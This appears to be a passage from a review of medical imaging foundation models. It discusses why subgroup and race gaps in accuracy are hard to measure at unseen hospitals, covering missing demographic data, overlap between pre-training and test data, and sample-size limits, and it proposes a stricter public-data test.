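Only the REMEDIS tests on skin and mammography used data new to both parts of the model and compared groups at the new site, but they did not compare racial groups.

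Missing demographic records are one obstacle to measuring subgroup gaps. Azizi and colleagues could not have measured a race gap in their chest X-ray test of REMEDIS, because the images from the unseen hospital, the NIH, have no data on race. Of the five common collections, only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert include it, and they pre-trained the model on both. The Brazilian eye dataset records nationality, which is the same for every patient. Even NYU could match only 155,064 of its 282,693 pre-training patients to demographic records, and a third of those had no usable entry for race or ethnicity, so race is known for about 36% of the patients.

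Another obstacle is that large pre-training sets often include images from the usual test hospitals, as Lotfinia and colleagues found when they tested RAD-DINO. The same problem occurs in eye imaging. Queiroz and colleagues report that 9.8% of the retinal photographs used to pre-train RETFound, or about 88,600, came from EyePACS, an American collection. Yet *A systematic review of vision and vision-language foundation models in ophthalmology* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists EyePACS as RETFound's external test in one table and as internal data in another. The review marks all ten models it covers as externally validated, but the entry for one reads "Yes (Internal)".

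Even when no patient appears in both the pre-training and test data, the encoder may have learned the test hospital's scanners and protocols. A comparison of Neuro-JEPA with NeuroVFM, an encoder pre-trained on about 5.2 million scans from the University of Michigan's health system, gives a rough idea of how much this can matter. Neuro-JEPA's mean AUROC was 0.053 higher at NYU and 0.016 higher at Massachusetts General Hospital, which had contributed to neither encoder. If familiarity with NYU explained the whole difference between these two leads, it would have raised AUROC by about 0.04, as much as many subgroup gaps. The diagnoses and labels also differed between the hospitals, so the true figure is uncertain.

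Pre-training on a hospital's unlabelled images can be a sensible way to prepare a model for that hospital. However, the results of testing the model there apply only to hospitals that can contribute images, not to those that buy the finished model.

The number of patients also limits how precisely a study can measure subgroup gaps. If two groups each have 500 sick and 500 healthy patients, and the AUROC is 0.85 in both, the margin of error for the gap is about ±0.034. In the British mammography test set, 2% of cases had cancer, so finding 500 cancers in one group would take about 25,000 women from that group. Few external datasets are that large, which may be one reason so many studies report only overall accuracy. Recent external tests of CT models, such as *BenchX*, often do compare groups, but they evaluate finished detectors and do not vary the pre-training.

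### Chest X-ray models at unseen hospitals

Two chest X-ray studies compared subgroup gaps at other hospitals between models with different pre-training, and they found opposite results. Moroianu and colleagues found that pre-training on synthetic X-rays gave a higher AUROC and a smaller gap in missed illness than pre-training on ImageNet at Stanford, the NIH and the Spanish hospital behind PadChest. Yang, Liu and colleagues found that CheXzero had smaller gaps than a supervised network in Boston but generally larger ones elsewhere.

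The gains from synthetic X-rays may reflect better accuracy for every group rather than a special benefit for the worst-served ones. The gap in missed illness between age and sex groups shrank by about a fifth at each of the three hospitals. The gap would also shrink by a fifth if a better model missed a fifth fewer sick patients in every group. Patients in the worst-served group would still benefit most in absolute terms, because the model had missed more of them.

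Public data would allow a stricter test for race. Researchers could pre-train one encoder on photographs and another on X-rays from the NIH, PadChest and VinDr-CXR. They could then train a classifier on each encoder with Boston images, test both on Stanford images, and repeat this with the hospitals swapped. Both hospitals record race, and neither encoder would have seen their images. Testing the two models on the same resampled patients, as Lotfinia and colleagues did, would show whether any difference between their race gaps was larger than expected by chance.
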